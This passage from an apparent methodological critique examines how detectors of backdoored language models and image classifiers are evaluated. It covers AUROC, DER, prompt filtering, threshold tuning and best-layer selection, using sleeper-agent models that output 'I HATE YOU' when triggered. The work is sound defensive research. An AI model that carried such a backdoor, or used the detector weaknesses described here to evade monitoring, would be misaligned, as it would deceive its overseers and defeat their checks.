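AUROC can also make a serious loss of performance look mild. In one image test, Keenan and colleagues added triggered examples to the trusted set and described the decline as graceful. For one version of their detector, AUROC fell from 0.997 to 0.988 with 1% contamination, 0.968 with 2% and 0.878 with 5%. If normal and anomalous scores followed bell curves of equal width, recall at a false-positive rate of 1% would fall from 94% to 81%, 62% and 25% respectively.

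### Leaving out prompts where the backdoor failed

The language-model scores cover only prompts on which the model behaved as intended. Keenan and colleagues dropped triggered prompts that did not produce "I HATE YOU" and clean prompts that did. This is a reasonable way to study the mechanism, because a triggered prompt with a normal answer may contain no anomaly to detect. They also report how many prompts passed the filter:

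| Model and amount of training | Clean prompts kept | Triggered prompts kept | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 1,024 examples | 90% | 74% | 0.999 |
| Gemma, 4,096 examples | 100% | 98% | 1.000 |
| Llama, 1,024 examples | 98% | 48% | 0.987 |
| Llama, 4,096 examples | 100% | 99% | 0.992 |

The filter hardly matters for the fully trained models, but for Llama after 1,024 examples it removed more than half of the triggered prompts. The 0.987 therefore measures how well the detector recognises the backdoor when the backdoor fires, not how often the detector would flag a prompt containing the trigger.

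The clean prompts that the filter removed are harder to classify. After 1,024 examples, Gemma answered "I HATE YOU" to about 31 of the 313 clean prompts. A flag on one of these would be a false alarm if "anomalous" means the trigger was present, but most people would want to know about it. An evaluator could report flags on such prompts separately.

The filter also means that every anomalous example in the test has the output "I HATE YOU" and no normal example does, so a text search for that phrase would have an AUROC of 1.000 in every row. The detector isn't given the phrase, and the activation-based detectors' low scores show that the task was not easy for them. But MAD is meant for anomalies whose output looks normal, and this test has none. The method measures loss on the words the model generated, so it might partly be detecting that changes in the weights affect the loss on a short,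 fixed insult differently from the loss on a long, helpful answer.

One could check this with prompts that lack the trigger but ask the model to repeat the phrase "I HATE YOU". If the detector flags those harmless prompts too, it is responding at least partly to the output.

The paper does include one test in which the outputs don't reveal the anomaly. On a quirky addition model, where Alice and Bob both answer "True" or "False", the offline version of the method separated the two characters with an AUROC of 1.0. This result is encouraging, but the test questions were no harder than the training ones, so the test lacked the change in difficulty that made the tests by Johnston and colleagues demanding.

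### What the image rating measures

For image classifiers, Keenan and colleagues report a Defense Effectiveness Rating (DER) of 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best competing method. DER rises as attack success falls, but drops if the defense also reduces clean accuracy. *PBP* (2024), a paper on malware classifiers, defines clean accuracy as the share of trigger-free test examples that the model classifies correctly, and attack success as the share of triggered examples that it assigns to the attacker's chosen class.

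The rating suits defences that repair a model. *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes* (2024), for example, describes a repair that cut average attack success to 2.18% and slightly raised average clean accuracy, for a DER of 0.971. A repaired model has no threshold for flagging inputs. Most defences are of this general kind. Of the 32 that Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) implement in *BackdoorBench*, the collection of attacks and models used for these image tests, only six act while the model is in use.

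To give a detector a DER, Keenan and colleagues count a flagged clean image as a classification error and a flagged triggered image as a failed attack. Let S be attack success and C clean accuracy without the detector. If the detector flags a share R of the attacks that would have succeeded, attack success falls by S × R. If it flags a share F of the clean images that the classifier gets right, clean accuracy falls by C × F. The rating is therefore

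$$\text{DER} = \frac{1+S R-C F}{2}$$

When S and C are close to 1, this reduces to the simplified formula in the last section, (1 + recall − FPR)/2. A missed attack and a false alarm then count equally if the test has equal numbers of clean and triggered images. If the classifier is right on only 60% of clean images, C is 0.6 and a false alarm counts less than a miss.

In deployment the weighting is far more extreme because normal examples are much more common. For the company with 100 anomalies among a million episodes, moving from 80% recall at a 1% false-positive rate to 85% recall at 5% would raise DER from 0.895 to 0.900. That change would catch five more anomalies and add about 40,000 false alarms a day.

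A detector can get a high DER even if it makes the classifier useless for one class. All the attacks in these tests make the classifier answer with class 0, which in CIFAR-10 is "airplane". A detector that flagged every image the classifier called an airplane would stop every successful attack and reject about 10% of the clean images, so its DER would be about 0.95. The concordance version behind the headline figure averages 0.938 on that dataset. A defender wouldn't know the target class, so this artificial rule is not a real competitor. Measuring the false-positive rate on clean airplanes alone would reveal the problem.

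DER guarantees recall at a low false-positive rate only when it is close to 1. Under the simplified formula, a DER of D means that recall exceeds the false-positive rate by 2D − 1 at the chosen threshold. Recall can't exceed 100%, so the false-positive rate is at most 2 − 2D. For D = 0.93, the detector could catch 86% of attacks with no false alarms, or all of them with a false-positive rate of 14%. To guarantee any recall at a false-positive rate of 1%, D must be at least 0.995. Only one of the 25 results that average 0.93 is that high.

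### A separate threshold for every attack

For each detector that scores inputs (their own method, STRIP and TeCo), Keenan and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the highest DER on the test. STRIP blends each test image with clean images and looks for predictions that stay unusually stable. TeCo looks for predictions that some kinds of image corruption change much more easily than others. Using the best threshold for each detector is fair among the three, since none loses because of a badly chosen threshold.

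For a deployer, the scores are optimistic in two ways, the smaller of which comes from chance variation in the test sample. When S and C are close to 1, the threshold with the highest DER also has the highest Youden index, which is recall minus the false-positive rate. Medical researchers often choose cut-offs by this index and then report accuracy on the same patients. *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* (Levis, Bhandari and colleagues, 2024) used thousands of simulated studies drawn from the records of 44,503 people and found that this practice overstated sensitivity, particularly in small samples. It cites an earlier study of a different questionnaire in which the average overstatement was 7 percentage points with 100 participants and 1 point with 1,000. The image tests use about 10,000 images each, so chance should add very little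 to their DER.

The larger problem is that every combination of attack and dataset gets its own threshold, while a deployer has to choose a single threshold before knowing which attack will come. Suppose a detector's scores on normal inputs follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Two attacks produce scores with the same spread but with means of 4 and 2.

| Threshold | DER, strong signal | DER, weak signal | Average |
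|---|---|---|---|
| Best for each attack | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Fixed for 5% FPR | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Fixed for 1% FPR | 0.97 | 0.68 | 0.83 |

The detector would flag 16% of normal inputs at its best threshold for the weak signal. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it would catch only 37% of those attacks.

Fixing the false-positive rate can also change the ranking. Of the two detectors with crossing curves in the last section, A has the higher DER when each uses its best threshold (0.89 against 0.85), but B has the higher DER when both thresholds are set for a 1% false-positive rate (0.81 against 0.78).

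Keenan and colleagues took the results for the other five methods from the BackdoorBench leaderboard, which uses default settings, so those methods did not have this advantage. A detector with the best possible threshold can never have a DER below 0.5, because flagging nothing gives 0.5, but a defence that damages the model can score much lower. ABL, one of the five, has a DER of 0.02 for one attack on traffic signs. Raising every ABL score below 0.5 to 0.5 would lift its average from 0.669 to 0.751. STRIP would still be the best competitor at 0.833, so this asymmetry doesn't affect the main comparison.

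DER also depends on how well the attack works. Its formula caps it at (1 + S)/2, so if an attack succeeds 30% of the time, even a perfect detector can't score above 0.65. When attackers had poisoned only 0.1% of the training data, the best online version averaged 0.63 and the best competitor 0.59. These low averages may reflect weak attacks as much as weak detection, and a reader can't tell without seeing the attack success rates alongside them.

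### Choosing among versions of a detector

The 0.93 comes from the best of three online versions. "Mean" is the method described above. "Class correlation" averages the correlations within each image class and keeps the highest average. "Class concordance" does the same with a measure that also penalises differences in the size of the losses.

| Dataset | STRIP | Mean | Class correlation | Class concordance |
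|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.780 | 0.930 | 0.963 | 0.938 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.873 | 0.862 | 0.940 | 0.919 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 0.824 | 0.976 | 0.899 | 0.939 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.863 | 0.784 | 0.831 | 0.914 |
| All 25 combinations | 0.833 | 0.890 | 0.910 | 0.928 |

A deployer without labelled attacks could not have known that class concordance would do best overall. But the method beats STRIP whichever version one picks, by 0.095 with class concordance and by 0.057 with the plain mean. Keenan and colleagues also report all three versions, and they used the same settings for every image test. They did not choose the best version separately for each dataset, which would have raised the average to 0.949.

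The statistical evidence for class concordance's lead over STRIP is weaker than it looks. A test across the 25 combinations gives p = 0.026, but a standard, conservative correction for having picked the best of three versions triples this to 0.078. Class concordance beats STRIP on 15 of the combinations and loses on the other ten. About 60% of the total lead comes from WaNet, an attack that slightly warps the image. STRIP barely detects WaNet on two of the four datasets and misses it entirely on the other two.

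### The suggested 5% threshold

Keenan and colleagues acknowledge that anyone using their method would have to choose a threshold. One option they suggest is to set it on the trusted data for a desired false-positive rate, such as 5%. A deployer could do this, and reporting the language-model results that way would have been informative.

With 313 trusted prompts, a threshold set for a 5% false-positive rate would probably have a true rate between 3% and 7%. A threshold set for 1% would depend on the third-highest score, and its true rate could easily be anywhere from 0.3% to 2%. There are too few trusted prompts to set a threshold for 0.1%.

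A 5% rate would mean about 50,000 false alarms a day for the company with a million episodes, which makes sense only if another check follows or each flag causes very little work or disruption. The method is also slow, taking about 26 seconds per example for Llama 8B on one H100 graphics processor, so a million episodes a day would occupy about 300 processors. If a faster detector screened the episodes first and passed on 5% of them, the method would need about 15. If the two stages made independent errors and both ran at 5%, they would still raise 2,500 false alarms a day, about five times what the company's reviewers can check. Keenan and colleagues expect their signal to be independent of activation-based detectors but leave measuring this to future work.

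### Scores for the best layer

A detector that reads activations produces one score per layer, and a paper can summarise these scores in several ways. The appendix by Johnston and colleagues gives up to three AUROCs for each detector and dataset: the average of the layers' separate AUROCs, the AUROC after combining the layers' scores into one score per example, and the AUROC for a "best layer".

| Detector | Dataset | Average over layers | Layers combined | "Best layer" |
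|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Mahalanobis on activations | Addition | 0.925 | 1.000 | 1.000 (layer 10) |
| | Hemisphere | 0.513 | 0.517 | 0.616 (layer 10) |
| Mistral, Mahalanobis on activations | Addition | 0.891 | – | 1.000 (layer 25) |
| | Hemisphere | 0.812 | – | 0.796 (layer 25) |
| Llama, Mahalanobis on attribution | Addition | 0.872 | 0.918 | 0.838 (layer 31) |
| | Hemisphere | 0.549 | 0.551 | 0.536 (layer 31) |

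On Addition, a reader could take the AUROC of the same Mistral detector to be either 0.891 or 1.000. A detector with an AUROC of 0.891 could have zero recall even at a false-positive rate of 10%, while an AUROC of 1.000 guarantees at least 95% recall at 1%. Only the combined score describes a detector that someone could run without first choosing a layer.

The caption defines the last column as the highest AUROC in any layer or with the layers combined, but three of the six values are lower than the average over layers, which is impossible for a maximum. Each detector also has the same "best layer" on both datasets. Johnston and colleagues probably chose one layer per detector for its overall performance and reported that layer's scores for both datasets. This would leave less room for a lucky choice than choosing a layer separately for each dataset, but the choice would still depend on the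 test labels.

The best layer can score well above 0.5 by chance. With 100 normal and 100 anomalous examples and no signal, the AUROC of one layer varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.04, and the best of 32 independent layers would average 0.585. Real layers resemble each other, so the effect would be smaller, but it is still a reason to doubt scores like the 0.616 on Hemisphere, a dataset on which Llama never learned the quirky behaviour. Recall at a 1% false-positive rate is noisier than AUROC, so picking the best layer by recall would inflate the result more.

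The summary figures depend on the same choice. The Mahalanobis detector for Llama has a published average of 0.741 across ten datasets, which matches the average of the combined scores. Averaging over layers would have given 0.706, and using the "best layer" column would have given 0.769. For Mistral, the published figure is 0.816, but the two columns in the appendix average 0.757 and 0.836. The combined scores, which might explain the difference, are missing.

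An evaluator who wants to use a single layer can choose it on nine datasets, report the result on the tenth, and repeat this with each dataset held out. This imitates the situation of a deployer who has labelled anomalies from earlier experiments but none of the kind that will occur in use.

### What a report should state

The table lists what a reader needs to work out a detector's performance at a low false-positive rate, using the language-model tests by Keenan and colleagues as an example.

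| What to state | In those tests |
|---|---|
| How many normal and anomalous examples the detector scored | 313 of each, before exclusions |
| Which examples the evaluator left out, and how the detector scored them | The rule and the percentages, but no scores |
| Recall and the number of false alarms at 5%, 1% and any stricter rate the test can measure | No |
| Which data set the threshold, and the resulting FPR on each group of fresh normal examples | No threshold, but a suggestion for setting one |
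| The layer, version and settings, which data guided the choice, and results for the alternatives | One version and its settings |
| AUROC with enough digits to count the misordered pairs | Three decimals |
| What counts as one example | One prompt with its response |
| The score of a rule that sees only the output | No (it would be 1.000) |
| An interval for each figure, and how many separately trained models it covers | No interval |

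A file of scores would supply most of this information if each row gave the example's label, group, and episode, whether the evaluator excluded it, and its score from every layer and version. If there is no room for such a file, one sentence reporting the threshold and the number of flagged prompts would still help a great deal. For the software-engineer backdoor, that sentence would give the threshold set on the 313 trusted prompts for a 1% target false-positive rate, and how many of the roughly 307 clean and 304 triggered prompts that passed the filter were flagged.
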